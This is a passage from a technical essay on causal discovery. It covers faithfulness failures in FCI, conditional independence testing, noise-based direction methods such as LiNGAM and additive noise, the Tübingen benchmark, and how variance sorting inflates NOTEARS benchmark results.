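The last column is based on the standard test at the 5% level. Even with millions of records, most of these small, sparse models contain a dependence that the test will probably miss.

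A missed dependence doesn't necessarily spoil the result, because the PC algorithm and FCI don't test every possible combination of variables. When Uhler and colleagues counted only the correlations between variables joined by an edge, given small sets of other variables, the shares fell slightly. Excluding weak effects helped in sparse graphs but not in dense ones, where many paths can cancel even if each effect is strong. When one variable affects another along eight separate two-step paths, their formula implies that at least 64% of models fall below the 0.001 threshold.

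### No guarantee at any sample size

If the true distribution is faithful, FCI's probability of error goes to zero as the sample grows. Robins and colleagues prove that this convergence can be arbitrarily slow, so no sample size guarantees even an approximately reliable answer for all faithful distributions.

In their smoking example, if the effect of smoking is 0.721 instead of 0.72, the distribution is faithful, but the correlation between smoking and disease is only 0.001. With 10,000 records, a test at the 5% level misses this correlation about 95% of the time. With ten million records, a test would usually detect it, but would usually miss the correlation produced by an effect of 0.7201. For every sample size, there is a strong effect that the data can't distinguish from no effect.

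The theorem covers every kind of test, including Bayesian tests and those that score whole graphs. Recording more variables doesn't help as long as some common cause might still be unmeasured. The theorem also rules out confidence intervals that are valid at large sample sizes and eventually exclude every wrong value. Randomized experiments avoid the problem because randomization removes the arrow from the unmeasured common cause to the treatment.

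*A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects* partly addresses this result by replacing faithfulness with k-triangle-faithfulness, an assumption that does allow guarantees at a known sample size. According to Uhler and colleagues, this assumption is less restrictive than requiring every relevant correlation to exceed a threshold, but the method must sometimes return "undecidable".

### Testing conditional independence

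FCI also depends on tests of conditional independence, which are much harder to construct than tests of ordinary independence. To test whether X and Y are independent, a researcher can shuffle the values of Y many times and check whether the real data look unusual next to the shuffled data. To test whether they are independent given severity, the researcher can shuffle separately within the mild cases and the severe cases. But if the third variable is continuous, such as an exact blood pressure, no two patients have the same value, so there are no groups to shuffle within.

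Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that the difficulty is fundamental. Suppose that Z is continuous and a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z. Then, at any sample size, the test detects any particular conditional dependence at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random in 5% of cases. A useful test therefore has to assume something about how X and Y depend on Z.

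Shah and Peters propose a test with a fairly mild assumption. It uses any regression method to predict X and Y separately from Z, then checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. The false alarm rate is approximately right for large samples if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than one over the number of records. However, the test can miss dependences that leave the errors uncorrelated.

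Testing instead whether the errors are fully independent can produce false alarms. Suppose Z affects only how much X and Y each vary. X and Y are then independent given Z, but their errors tend to be large in the same cases.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to the 2026 Scientist AI design, in which every statement is either true or false. But holding 20 statements fixed divides the data into more than a million groups, most of which would contain few or no cases. Robins and colleagues note that the same difficulty arises if the number of groups grows with the sample size.

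### Errors that spread

FCI uses the result of each test in later steps, so one error can affect several edges. Suppose an infection causes inflammation, which slightly raises two markers in the blood. The correlation is 0.7 between infection and inflammation, 0.2 between inflammation and each marker, and therefore 0.04 between the markers. With 1,000 records, a test at the 5% level misses the correlation between the markers about three times in four. FCI then treats the markers as independent and makes inflammation a collider between them. If the other tests are correct, the rule used to infer that smoking causes cancer now leads to the conclusion that inflammation causes the infection.

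Colombo and colleagues describe a "superconservative" version of FCI that would catch this error. It looks for every set of neighbours that separates the two markers. Here it would find that the markers appear independent both with and without conditioning on inflammation. Because these results conflict about whether inflammation is a collider, the algorithm would leave the marks undecided.

A method that scores whole graphs doesn't have to make a yes-or-no decision about each independence. In the infection example, typical data favour the correct pattern of independences over the mistaken one by only about 2 to 1, so a Bayesian method would keep both patterns and leave the direction uncertain. MAGs make this approach more practical when variables may be missing, because a given set of recorded variables has only finitely many MAGs. Richardson and Spirtes show that, for normally distributed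 data, each MAG also has a definite number of parameters. Common scores require this number, and models with explicit hidden variables often don't have one.

### Faster and newer methods

Step 3 takes most of FCI's time. A Possible-D-SEP set of 30 variables has more than a billion subsets, and Colombo and colleagues regard larger sets as infeasible. Their alternative, RFCI, skips this step and makes a few extra checks before it draws arrowheads. RFCI may keep some edges that FCI would remove, but Colombo and colleagues prove that its causal conclusions are correct in the limit of unlimited data. In their simulations, RFCI and the versions of FCI made similar numbers of errors, and only RFCI was fast enough for large graphs. Another algorithm, FCI+, gives the same information as FCI. *Comparative Benchmarking of Causal Discovery Techniques* (2017) reports that FCI+'s running time grows only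 polynomially when the true graph is sparse, whereas FCI's can grow exponentially.

*Iterative Causal Discovery in the Possible Presence of Latent Confounders* (2021) introduces a method that users can stop after any round and still get a correct, though less informative, graph if the tests are correct. It also describes GFCI, which adds a score-based search to improve accuracy on small samples but needs extra assumptions to justify the score. SALAD, from *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* (2024), scores graphs that include the hidden variables and the causal relations among them.

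*FoundCause* (2026) instead uses a foundation model for causal discovery that allows for hidden common causes. Foundation models are large neural networks that developers train once and then apply to many problems. Such a model can avoid the slow search through subsets, but when two graphs fit a dataset equally well, its training examples or design must determine which one it ranks higher.

### Turning circles into probabilities

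A circle in a PAG means that the independences are compatible with either a tail or an arrowhead. It doesn't mean that each has a probability of 50%. A system that must give probabilities therefore needs more than a PAG.

Some questions have the same answer in every graph that a PAG represents. Zhang extends the do-calculus to PAGs so that each rule applies only when it is valid for all of those graphs. In the smoking example, the extended rules give the effect of smoking on lung cancer even though the PAG has circles elsewhere.

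In the two-coin example, X and Y are both 1 in 45% of records, and X is 0 in another 50%. Under the PAG X o–o Y, if someone set X to 1 in every case, Y could therefore be 1 in anywhere from 45% to 95% of cases. Averaging over X → Y, Y → X and the hidden coin with equal probabilities gives (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3, or about 63%. Including models that combine a direct effect with a hidden cause would change this figure.

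Tails and arrowheads are not certain either, because they depend on the tests and on faithfulness. Robins and colleagues consider a Bayesian who finds that X and Y appear independent. If the prior gives a fixed probability to no hidden common cause and is smooth over the strengths of effects, the probability that X causes Y goes to zero as the data grow. But if the prior probability of no hidden common cause is very small relative to the sample size, the Bayesian stays undecided about whether X causes Y. A system that expected nearly every pair of variables to have a hidden common cause would therefore draw weaker conclusions than FCI.

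The prior in the 2026 Scientist AI design is not smooth in this sense, because it gives some probability even to programs in which two effects cancel exactly. If such a program and a shorter one with no effect at all fit the records equally well, the shorter one remains more probable. For a thermostat, the shorter program would be wrong, and the system would need records of the heating, or of an experiment that switched it off, to correct the mistake.

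## Assumptions about mechanisms that reveal the direction of causation

If the data cover only two correlated variables, X and Y, FCI returns X o–o Y no matter how many cases it has, because it uses only independences. The data also contain the shape of the relation between X and Y, which can reveal the direction of causation if the mechanisms obey certain restrictions.

Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014) explain in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* why some restriction is necessary. Suppose X and Y vary continuously. For each case, let N be the percentile of its Y among the cases with the same X. N is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every value of X, so it is independent of X. X and N together determine Y, so an equation Y = f(X, N) fits the data perfectly. Exchanging X and Y gives an equation for the opposite direction that fits just as well.

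The methods below exclude most such equations. They also generally assume that X and Y have no hidden common cause and do not each affect the other, and that neither influenced which cases entered the data.

### Linear effects with non-Gaussian noise

Suppose X causes Y through the equation Y = X + N, where X and N are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The best straight line for predicting Y from X is Y = X. The residual, the part of Y that the line does not predict, is N, which is independent of X.

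The best line for predicting X from Y has a slope equal to the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of Y. This is (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2, so the residual is X − Y/2 = (X − N)/2. Its covariance with Y is half the variance of X minus half the variance of N, which is zero. The residual is therefore uncorrelated with Y, but it still depends on Y:

| Y | Possible values of X | Possible values of the residual |
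|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

An analyst who requires a linear equation with independent noise can therefore accept X → Y and reject Y → X.

If X and N instead have Gaussian distributions with equal variances, the slope is again 1/2 and the residual is again uncorrelated with Y. But the residual and Y are now jointly Gaussian, so being uncorrelated makes them independent, and the equation X = Y/2 + noise fits perfectly. In a plot of X against N, uniform variables fill a square and Gaussian ones form a round cloud. Replacing X and N by their sum and difference rotates the plot by 45 degrees, which turns the square into a diamond but leaves the cloud round. With Gaussian variables, the direction remains undetermined unless the analyst knows something more, for example that both noise terms have the same variance.

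Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues (2006) extended the idea to many variables in *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery*. Their model, LiNGAM, assumes linear equations, a graph without loops, and independent non-Gaussian noise for each variable. Under these assumptions, unlimited data determine the whole graph and every coefficient. LiNGAM does not assume faithfulness, so it can find effects that cancel exactly, as long as the data include all the variables involved.

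The method uses independent component analysis, which recovers independent signals from mixtures of them, such as individual voices from the recordings of several microphones in a room. In the example, it would recover the signals X and Y − X, but it would not identify which signal is which variable's noise. Each variable must appear in its own noise term. X does not contain Y, so it can't be Y's noise and must be X's. Y's noise is then Y − X, which gives Y = X + N.

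A hidden common cause breaks the method because it makes the noise terms of its effects dependent. Shimizu and colleagues provide tests that can detect some violations of the assumptions, but they stress that only controlled experiments can confirm a causal model.

### Curved effects with additive noise

Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues (2008), in *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models*, allow any smooth function in place of the straight line:

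Y = f(X) + N

A nonlinear mechanism can reveal the direction of causation even when the cause and the noise are both Gaussian. Suppose X causes Y through Y = X² + N, where the noise N is small. When Y is near 4, X is near either 2 or −2, but when Y is near 0, X is near 0 too. X therefore can't be written as a function of Y plus noise that has the same distribution for every Y. Monotonic functions such as x + x³ also reveal the direction, because the spread of X then changes with Y.

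Hoyer and colleagues prove that both directions can fit only if the function f, the distribution of X, and the distribution of the noise together satisfy a particular differential equation. For nearly any given f and noise distribution, the distributions of X that satisfy it form a family with at most three free parameters, within an infinite-dimensional space of possible distributions.

The linear Gaussian case is one exception. Another is Y = N − X, where X and N have Gumbel distributions, which are skewed. The reverse equation, X = log(1 + e^(−Y)) + noise, also holds with noise that is independent of Y. LiNGAM would still find the direction because it allows only linear equations. A more flexible class of equations can describe more of the true mechanisms but also more false ones.

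To use the method, an analyst fits a curve in each direction and tests whether the residuals are independent of the supposed cause. The p-value is the probability of seeing at least as much dependence if they really were independent. Hoyer and colleagues report the following results:

| Proposed cause → effect | p-value | p-value for the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a geyser's eruption → wait until the next one | 0.5 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
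| Age of an abalone → length of its shell | 0.19 | Below 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Altitude of a weather station → temperature | 0.017 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Wait before a geyser's eruption → length of that eruption | Below 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

In the last row, the method rejects both directions, which correctly shows that the model doesn't fit. A program that had to choose the direction with the higher p-value would infer that an eruption's length causes the wait before it. The method would also reject both directions for the altitude data at the 2% level that Hoyer and colleagues used in their simulations.

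### Distorted measurements and uneven noise

Instruments often distort what they measure, for example by compressing high values. Zhang and Hyvärinen (2012), in *On the Identifiability of the Post-Nonlinear Causal Model*, allow for this with a second function, f₂, which must be invertible:

Y = f₂(f₁(X) + N)

This also covers multiplicative noise, because Y = X × N is the same as Y = exp(log X + log N) when X and N are positive.

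Zhang and Hyvärinen prove that, for smooth functions and noise that can take any value, both directions fit in only five types of cases. One is the linear Gaussian case. The other four require the density p(v) of the noise to have one of two special forms:

- log p(v) = c₁e^(c₂v) + c₃v + c₄, which includes the Gumbel distribution
- p(v) proportional to (c₁e^(c₂v) + c₃e^(c₄v))^c₅

If f₁ is not invertible, as with X², the direction is identifiable under the same smoothness conditions.

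The abalone data violate the additive model in a different way, because shell length varies more at some ages than at others. A location-scale noise model lets the cause change the amount of noise:

Y = f(X) + g(X) × N, where g is always positive

In *On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Location-Scale Noise Models* (2022), Immer, Schultheiss and colleagues prove that both directions can fit only if a differential equation holds. They describe the exceptions as pathological and know of no complete list of them. According to *Skewness-Robust Causal Discovery in Location-Scale Noise Models* (2025), Strobl and Lasko extended the result to more than two variables, but their extension also requires every f to be nonlinear.

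The theorem applies only to variables without upper or lower limits, which excludes the uniform example. For any Y in that example, X is uniform around Y/2, and its range narrows as Y moves away from zero. The reverse equation is therefore

X = Y/2 + (1 − |Y|/2) × E

where E is uniform between −1 and 1 and independent of Y. This is a location-scale model in the wrong direction, and it fits perfectly. *On the pitfalls of Gaussian likelihood scoring for causal discovery* (2022) gives an example of the same kind. LiNGAM finds the right direction in these data, but LiNGAM would be wrong to assume constant noise for abalones.

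These equations don't apply directly to the true-or-false statements of the 2026 Scientist AI design, but a similar restriction, that errors are independent of the cause, can still help reveal the direction. Suppose X is true 80% of the time, and Y copies X with an independent 10% chance of error. X then differs from Y in 3% of the cases where Y is true and in 31% of those where Y is false. The errors are independent of X but not of Y, so under this restriction X must be the cause. The restriction doesn't determine the direction for the two fair coins that agree 90% of the time, because the error rate is 10% either way. If a mechanism may have different error rates for true and false causes, as a medical test usually does, both directions always fit.

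### Why the true direction may be simpler to describe

Real mechanisms need not have additive noise. In *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, Janzing and Schölkopf (2008) propose a more general reason for an asymmetry, that a cause is usually independent of the mechanism that turns it into an effect.

For example, people decided where to build weather stations, and physics determines how temperature falls with altitude. Knowing one doesn't help us predict the other. If meteorologists built more stations on mountains, the distribution of altitudes would change, but temperature would fall with altitude as before. In a model that treats temperature as the cause of altitude, the distribution of temperatures and the range of altitudes found at each temperature would both change, because both depend on where the stations are.

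Information-geometric causal inference (IGCI) applies this idea when there is almost no noise. Suppose X is uniform between 0 and 1 and Y = X². The values of Y are concentrated near 0, where the curve is flat. If Y were the cause, X would be √Y, and it would be a coincidence that the values of Y were most common where √Y is steepest.

Janzing and Schölkopf make the idea precise with Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object x. Two objects x and y share K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y) bits of information, which is the number of bits saved by describing them together. If two people write down the same 1,000 random digits, one probably copied from the other, or both copied from a third source. If they both write down the first 1,000 digits of π, their lists share little information, because a short program generates those digits.

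The algorithmic Markov condition states that, given the shortest description of its direct causes, an object shares no further information with anything it doesn't affect. This condition doesn't determine the direction between two objects. As *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) points out, describing x and then y takes the same number of bits as describing y and then x, up to a constant. Janzing and Schölkopf therefore add a postulate about probability distributions. If X causes Y, then, again up to a constant,

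K(P(X, Y)) = K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X))

The corresponding sum for the reverse direction is at least as large and at most twice as large. The rule is to prefer the direction with the smaller sum.

Suppose two machines make equal numbers of bolts. X is the machine that made a bolt, and Y is the bolt's length. Lengths have a Gaussian distribution with mean μ − λ for the first machine and μ + λ for the second, and standard deviation σ for both. Describing X → Y takes three numbers: μ, λ and σ. Describing Y → X takes the same three for the two humps in the distribution of lengths, plus two more for the S-shaped curve that gives the probability that a bolt of a given length came from the second machine. Those two are the curve's centre, which is μ, and its steepness, which depends on λ/σ². At 20 bits per number, X → Y takes 60 bits and Y → X takes 100. If length determined the machine, it would be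 a coincidence that the curve's centre lay exactly halfway between the humps.

The postulate can also rule out every graph, when none has mechanisms that are independent in this sense. Janzing and Schölkopf then suspect a hidden common cause, selection bias or a causal loop.

### Whether a prior for short programs finds the direction

If each extra bit halves a model's prior probability, the 40 extra bits make the reversed bolt model about a trillion times less probable. A Scientist AI that prefers short programs would then seem able to determine many causal directions from passive data alone.

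But this depends on how the prior measures length. The postulate adds up the lengths of separately written mechanisms, whereas the 2026 design favours short programs that contain all the mechanisms. A program for the reversed bolt model can store μ, λ and σ once and use Bayes' rule to compute both the distribution of lengths and the S-shaped curve. It needs 60 bits plus a routine for the calculation, and thousands of other pairs could use the same routine, so the remaining penalty for reversing an arrow could be very small.

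Designers could keep the 40-bit difference by counting the bits for each mechanism separately. However, this would also penalize true theories in which one law governs many variables, and the 2026 design relies on such sharing to make predictions about the future. The prior would need to favour reusing a general law without also favouring the reuse of numbers that coincide only because an arrow points the wrong way, and a preference for short programs doesn't achieve this by itself.

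The description language also matters, because changing it can alter description lengths by more than the length of a simple mechanism. A language with a built-in S-shaped curve and no Gaussian distribution would favour the reversed bolt model. Janzing and Schölkopf's equations hold only up to constants that depend on the language, and they don't specify how much shared information should count as significant for real objects. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so any working system has to use a substitute.

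The distribution of a cause is sometimes related to the mechanism that produces its effect. For example, a teacher may adjust the difficulty of an exam to the ability of the class, so the distribution of ability carries information about how marks depend on ability. Janzing and Schölkopf would take this as evidence of a further causal link, here from the class's ability to the exam's difficulty. A model that left out the teacher's adjustment could get the direction of causation between ability and marks wrong.

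### The Tübingen cause-effect pairs

Mooij and colleagues tested these ideas on 100 pairs of real variables from 37 datasets in fields such as meteorology, biology and economics. They used knowledge of the subject to justify which variable in each pair was the cause. The methods received only the variables' values and had to choose a direction for each of the 95 pairs in which both variables were single numbers. Pairs from the same dataset often resemble each other, so the researchers weighted them to count together as one pair.

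The original additive noise method of Hoyer and colleagues was correct 63% of the time, plus or minus 10 percentage points. A variant that compares entropies, which measure how spread out a distribution is, was correct 69% of the time, with the same error. Guessing would give 50%. Mooij and colleagues compared 37 methods, so some would probably have done well by luck. They estimate that an accuracy of 65% would have been statistically significant only with about 120 independent pairs, more than three times as many as they had.

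Results on smaller collections had looked better. Zhang and Hyvärinen report that the post-nonlinear model got the causal direction right for all eight pairs in an earlier challenge, which the Tübingen collection grew out of. Researchers had reported about 80% accuracy for IGCI, but Mooij and colleagues used more pairs and stricter weights and found that it did only somewhat better than chance. A method that scored the two directions by description length was hardly better than guessing.

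Rounding caused some of the failures. Real records repeat values because people write down only a few digits, and this makes some entropy estimates infinite. One additive noise variant ignored repeated values and did worse than chance. The original versions of IGCI with a uniform reference distribution fell to chance accuracy when noise a billionth the size of the data's variation was added. The original additive noise method was robust to such changes.

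Later work has not settled how well causal direction can be inferred from real pairs of variables. Immer and colleagues' location-scale method made no errors on five simulated datasets that roughly matched its assumptions when it used neural networks and a Gaussian likelihood. A version that tests residuals for independence had the best average accuracy over 13 benchmarks, including the Tübingen pairs. In *Causal Discovery and Classification Using Lempel-Ziv Complexity* (2024), a measure based on data compression gave the correct direction for 50.8% of 104 Tübingen pairs, compared with about 58% in earlier research on 95 pairs.

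If a method is right 63% of the time, its answer should move even odds to about 1.7 to 1, while the ten coin experiments moved them to 40 to 1. A system that treated additive noise as certain would be far more confident than 1.7 to 1, because the p-values for the two directions can differ by a factor of a hundred million, as they did for the geyser.

### Hidden causes, measurement error and selection

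Mooij and colleagues also simulated pairs with a hidden common cause about as strong as the effect of X on Y, and added measurement noise to both variables in all their simulations. Additive noise methods that tested residuals for independence still had accuracies of 63% to 85% across the real and simulated datasets. But one variable caused the other in every simulated pair, and Mooij and colleagues do not claim that the methods can recognize a pair connected only by a common cause.

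These methods can fail when two variables share a hidden cause, as in the barometer example. If the needle follows air pressure almost exactly, and rainfall is a function of pressure plus independent noise, then rainfall is also very nearly a function of the needle's position plus independent noise. An additive noise method would wrongly indicate that the needle causes rain. The linear tests in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Linear Non-Gaussian Structural Equation Models* (2023) can sometimes detect a hidden cause. They classified some of the 99 Tübingen pairs tested as pairs for which a linear model is tenable only with a confounder.

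Measurement error can reverse the inferred direction of causation. Suppose an abalone's shell length is exactly proportional to its age, and researchers measure length perfectly but estimate age with some error. The recorded age is then a linear function of length plus independent noise. Unless the variables are Gaussian, researchers using LiNGAM would conclude that length causes age.

Selection can do the same. In the example Y = X + N, suppose an analyst removes unusual cases, those with |X| + |N| > 1. This cuts the corners off the square and leaves a diamond. The possible values of N now depend on X, so the true direction no longer fits. In the reverse direction, the residual X − Y/2 is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5 whatever the value of Y. LiNGAM would therefore choose Y → X, and the analyst could not detect the error from the remaining records.

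## Causal discovery by continuous optimization, and a flaw in its benchmarks

With more than two variables, learning a causal graph is also a search problem, and exact methods for finding the best-scoring DAG can handle only a few dozen variables. Many faster methods change one arrow at a time. *DAGs with NO TEARS* (Zheng, Aragam and colleagues, 2018) replaced this search with a smooth optimization problem that standard numerical software can solve. The method, NOTEARS, did so well in simulations that many researchers built on it, but much of its success turned out to come from the way the field simulates data.

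### From graphs to smooth functions

NOTEARS assumes linear mechanisms, so a d × d matrix of numbers, W, can describe a causal model of d variables. The entry w_ij is the weight of the arrow from variable i to variable j, or zero if there is no arrow. The program looks for the W with the lowest loss:

F(W) = (1/2n) × ‖X − XW‖² + λ × Σ|w_ij|

X is the data, with one row for each of n records. The first term adds up the squared errors from predicting every variable from its parents. The second term penalizes large weights, which pushes unnecessary ones to zero. The user sets the strength of this penalty, λ.

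Minimizing this loss alone would usually produce a graph full of loops, because every variable helps to predict its neighbours. Zheng and colleagues therefore require the following function to be zero:

h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d

Here W∘W, which we can call A, is W with every entry squared. The matrix exponential exp(A) is I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …, where I is the identity matrix, and the trace, tr, is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. Each diagonal entry of Aᵏ is a sum over the routes of k arrows that lead from a variable back to itself, with each route contributing the product of its arrows' squared weights. If the graph has no loops, there are no such routes, so the trace is that of I, which is d, and h is zero. Any loop adds a positive amount, because squared weights can't be negative. For example, if X → Y has weight 1 and Y → X has weight 0.5, h is about 0.26. Reducing the second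 weight to 0.25 lowers h to about 0.06, and removing that arrow lowers it to zero.

Because h is smooth, a program can calculate which small changes to W would reduce it. NOTEARS works as follows:

1. Minimize F(W) + (ρ/2) × h(W)² + α × h(W) by adjusting all the weights together, with ρ large enough that h falls by a set proportion.
2. Increase α by ρ × h(W), which makes the remaining loops more costly.
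3. Repeat until h is almost zero, for example below 10⁻⁸. This usually takes fewer than ten rounds.
4. Delete every arrow whose weight is below a threshold, often 0.3.

This procedure can stop at a W that no small change would improve, even if a very different W has a lower loss. Zheng and colleagues compared its results with the exact optimum on graphs with ten variables and found them close. In larger simulations, NOTEARS made far fewer errors than a fast greedy search when the graphs had many arrows.

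Later methods also use a smooth function to detect loops but change other parts. GOLEM uses a Gaussian likelihood instead of the squared error and penalizes loops without strictly forbidding them. Its GOLEM-EV version assumes that all noise terms have equal variance, and its GOLEM-NV version lets the variances differ. DAGMA detects loops with the logarithm of a determinant instead of a matrix exponential. NOTEARS-MLP gives each variable a small neural network, so mechanisms can be nonlinear.

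### Variance reveals the causal order

Suppose the true graph is X → Y → Z, both weights are 1, and each variable has independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. Then X has variance 1, Y has variance 2 and Z has variance 3, because each variable after X equals the one before it plus its own noise.

The chain, its reverse and the fork with Y in the middle are Markov equivalent, and with Gaussian noise no amount of data can distinguish them without further assumptions. But the squared error differs between them. The table adds up the variance of X, Y and Z, in that order, that each graph leaves unexplained:

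| Graph | Original data | Every variable rescaled to variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.33 = 1.83 |
| X ← Y → Z | 0.5 + 2 + 1 = 3.5 | 0.5 + 1 + 0.33 = 1.83 |
| X ← Y ← Z | 0.5 + 0.67 + 3 = 4.17 | 0.5 + 0.33 + 1 = 1.83 |

On the original data, the true graph has the lowest error. Rescaling the variables makes all three graphs tie. If we instead change only X's units, from centimetres to millimetres, its variance becomes 100. The error is then 102 for the true graph and 53 for the fork, so minimizing the error reverses the arrow between X and Y.

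Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that this pattern dominates common benchmarks. They define varsortability as the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. A value of 1 means that sorting by variance gives a correct causal order, and 0.5 means that variance is uninformative. Benchmark designers typically draw weights between 0.5 and 2 in size, with either sign. Two-thirds of these weights are larger than 1 in size, which usually makes an effect more variable than its cause. Varsortability averaged more than 0.94 in the paper's linear simulations, but was only 0.57 on measurements of proteins in immune cells.

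To show how much this matters, Reisach and colleagues wrote a deliberately simple method, sortnregress, which sorts the variables by variance and then uses sparse regression to predict each one from those before it. On simulated graphs with 50 variables, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM. After they standardized the data, giving every variable mean 0 and variance 1, sortnregress did no better than the same regressions with the variables in random order. NOTEARS and GOLEM-EV also became far less accurate and could no longer find even the Markov equivalence class. For simulated three-variable chains, sorting by variance gave the right direction 97.5% of the time before standardization and 50% afterwards.

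The same pattern had already affected a competition on climate data in 2019, where ordinary regression on the original scale beat causal discovery algorithms.

### A clue that survives rescaling

Standardizing doesn't remove every trace of the causal order. In the example, the correlation is 0.71 between X and Y and 0.82 between Y and Z, whatever the units. The correlation rises along the chain because each variable inherits more variation than the one before it, while the noise added at each step stays the same. Between the ninth and tenth variables of such a chain, the correlation is 0.95.

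Reisach and colleagues tested a rule that picks the direction in which these correlations increase. On standardized data, the rule was right for 73% of three-variable chains and 97% of ten-variable chains.

*A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (2023) extends this idea to other graphs using R², the fraction of a variable's variance that the other variables together can predict. R²-sortability measures how well the order of increasing R² matches the causal order. The two orders can differ, as in the three-variable chain, where R² is 0.5 for X, 0.75 for Y and 0.67 for Z, so sorting by it puts X first but swaps Y and Z. In common simulations, however, they match well enough that a version of sortnregress based on R² recovers the graph equally well from original and standardized data.

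In *Standardizing Structural Causal Models*, Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues (2024) consider linear models with equal noise variances, weights all larger than 1 in absolute value, and graphs that have no loops even when the direction of the arrows is ignored. They prove that standardized data from these models still determine the direction of all but at most one edge in each connected group of edges that the independences leave undirected.

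### Simulating data without the clues

Ormaniec and colleagues propose to standardize each variable during the simulation, before using it to compute the next one. In the chain, Y = X + noise has variance 2, so the program divides Y by √2 and then computes Z. Z also has variance 2 before rescaling, and the correlation is 0.71 both between X and Y and between Y and Z. The reversed chain would give the same data. They prove that when the noise is Gaussian with equal variance, such simulations contain no extra information about direction for the class of graphs in their first theorem.

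In *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation*, Herman, Wahl and colleagues (2025) point out that the number of recorded ancestors is a modelling choice. If researchers leave X out of the chain, Y and Z still have variances 2 and 3, although Y now has no recorded cause. A realistic simulator therefore shouldn't make variance depend on a variable's place in the graph. Their simulator gives every variable a variance of 1 and draws the share of that variance due to noise from a distribution that depends only on how many parents the variable has.

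They don't try to make R² completely uninformative. When one cause has many effects, the effects together predict it well because their separate noise terms average out, but when many causes share one effect, nothing else in the graph can predict that effect's own noise. Causes should therefore have slightly higher R² than effects on average, which is the opposite of the pattern in the usual benchmarks.

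On the usual simulated data, NOTEARS was the most accurate of the methods that Herman and colleagues tested. On data from five repaired simulators, it lost far more accuracy than any other method. BOSS, which searches over orderings of the variables, was a close second on the usual data. It lost less accuracy than NOTEARS on the repaired data and was the most accurate method there. The PC algorithm, however, can benefit from a repair. Ormaniec and colleagues found that, on large graphs, it did better with data from their simulator than with ordinary standardized data, in which some variables almost determine others and little independent noise remains to test.

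### When equal noise is a fair assumption

Using variances to find causes is sometimes justified. Jonas Peters and Peter Bühlmann proved in 2014 that a linear Gaussian model is fully identifiable if all its noise variances are equal. That assumption might be reasonable for a signal that passes through identical relay stations, each adding the same amount of noise.

The assumption can identify the causal order even when sorting by variance fails. Suppose X → Y has weight 2, Y → Z has weight 0.5, and every noise variance is 1. The variances of X, Y and Z are then 1, 5 and 2.25, so sorting puts Z before Y. But a variable with causes must have a variance above 1, so X comes first. Given X, the remaining variance is 1 for Y and 1.25 for Z, so Y comes next.

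Standardizing the data breaks this assumption. In the original chain, the noise variances become 1, 0.5 and 0.33, so the loss NOTEARS uses no longer fits the data. To separate this effect from that of removing the variance order, Ormaniec and colleagues built models in which variance still rose along the causal order, with a varsortability of 0.99, but gave them the noise variances that result from each type of standardization. NOTEARS did better with the noise variances from their own simulator, which are closer to equal. The missing variance order is therefore probably not the only reason NOTEARS fails on ordinary standardized data.

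But there is little reason to expect equal noise in real data. Leaving X out of the chain is enough to violate the assumption, because Y's noise then includes X and has variance 2, while Z's still has variance 1. Measuring variables in the same unit doesn't guarantee comparable variances either. Reisach and colleagues give the example of a darts player whose distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from its target. Both are measured in centimetres, but the effect may vary much less than the cause.

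For the standardized chain, NOTEARS's loss gives three graphs the same error, so even a perfect optimizer couldn't choose between them. A method can also fail because its optimizer doesn't find the graph with the best score, and GOLEM-NV is an example. Its likelihood depends on the product of the unexplained variances. In the original chain, that product is 1 for all three graphs, so they score equally, as Markov equivalent graphs should. But the optimizer's first steps on the original data favour arrows into variables with low variance, and those arrows usually point the wrong way. With standardized data, GOLEM-NV does better but still doesn't recover the equivalence class.

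*DAGs with No Fears* (2020) tests the optimizer by adding an extra search step to several methods. In one set of simulations, this step reduced the average number of errors from 42.0 to 7.4 for fast greedy search, but only from 1.60 to 1.37 for NOTEARS. NOTEARS therefore left few errors for a better optimizer to correct on those data.

### Networks trained on simulated causal models

Since about 2022, researchers have also trained neural networks to infer graphs directly. They generate a dataset from each of many simulated SCMs and train the network to predict each SCM's graph from its data. *Arrow* (2026), for example, describes a network trained on more than 100 million such tasks. A trained network can analyse a new dataset in seconds or less.

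This training rewards the use of any clue that predicts the simulated graphs, even an accidental one. Ormaniec and colleagues tested a public version of AVICI, an early network of this kind, that had been trained on standardized data. When they removed the correlation clue, AVICI's accuracy fell, and so did the accuracy of sorting by R².

AVICI was doing what it was trained to do. It learns to approximate a posterior over graphs, with the simulator as the prior, and correlations in the simulated data do tend to rise along the causal order. Suppose such a network has to choose between the two directions of a standardized three-variable chain. If its simulator resembles that of Reisach and colleagues, its average confidence should be at least 73%, because a simple rule is right that often. If it was trained on the simulator that standardizes during generation and gives all variables equal Gaussian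 noise, it should give each direction a probability of 50%. More simulated data would bring each network closer to the correct probability under its own simulator, but would not show which simulator is more realistic.

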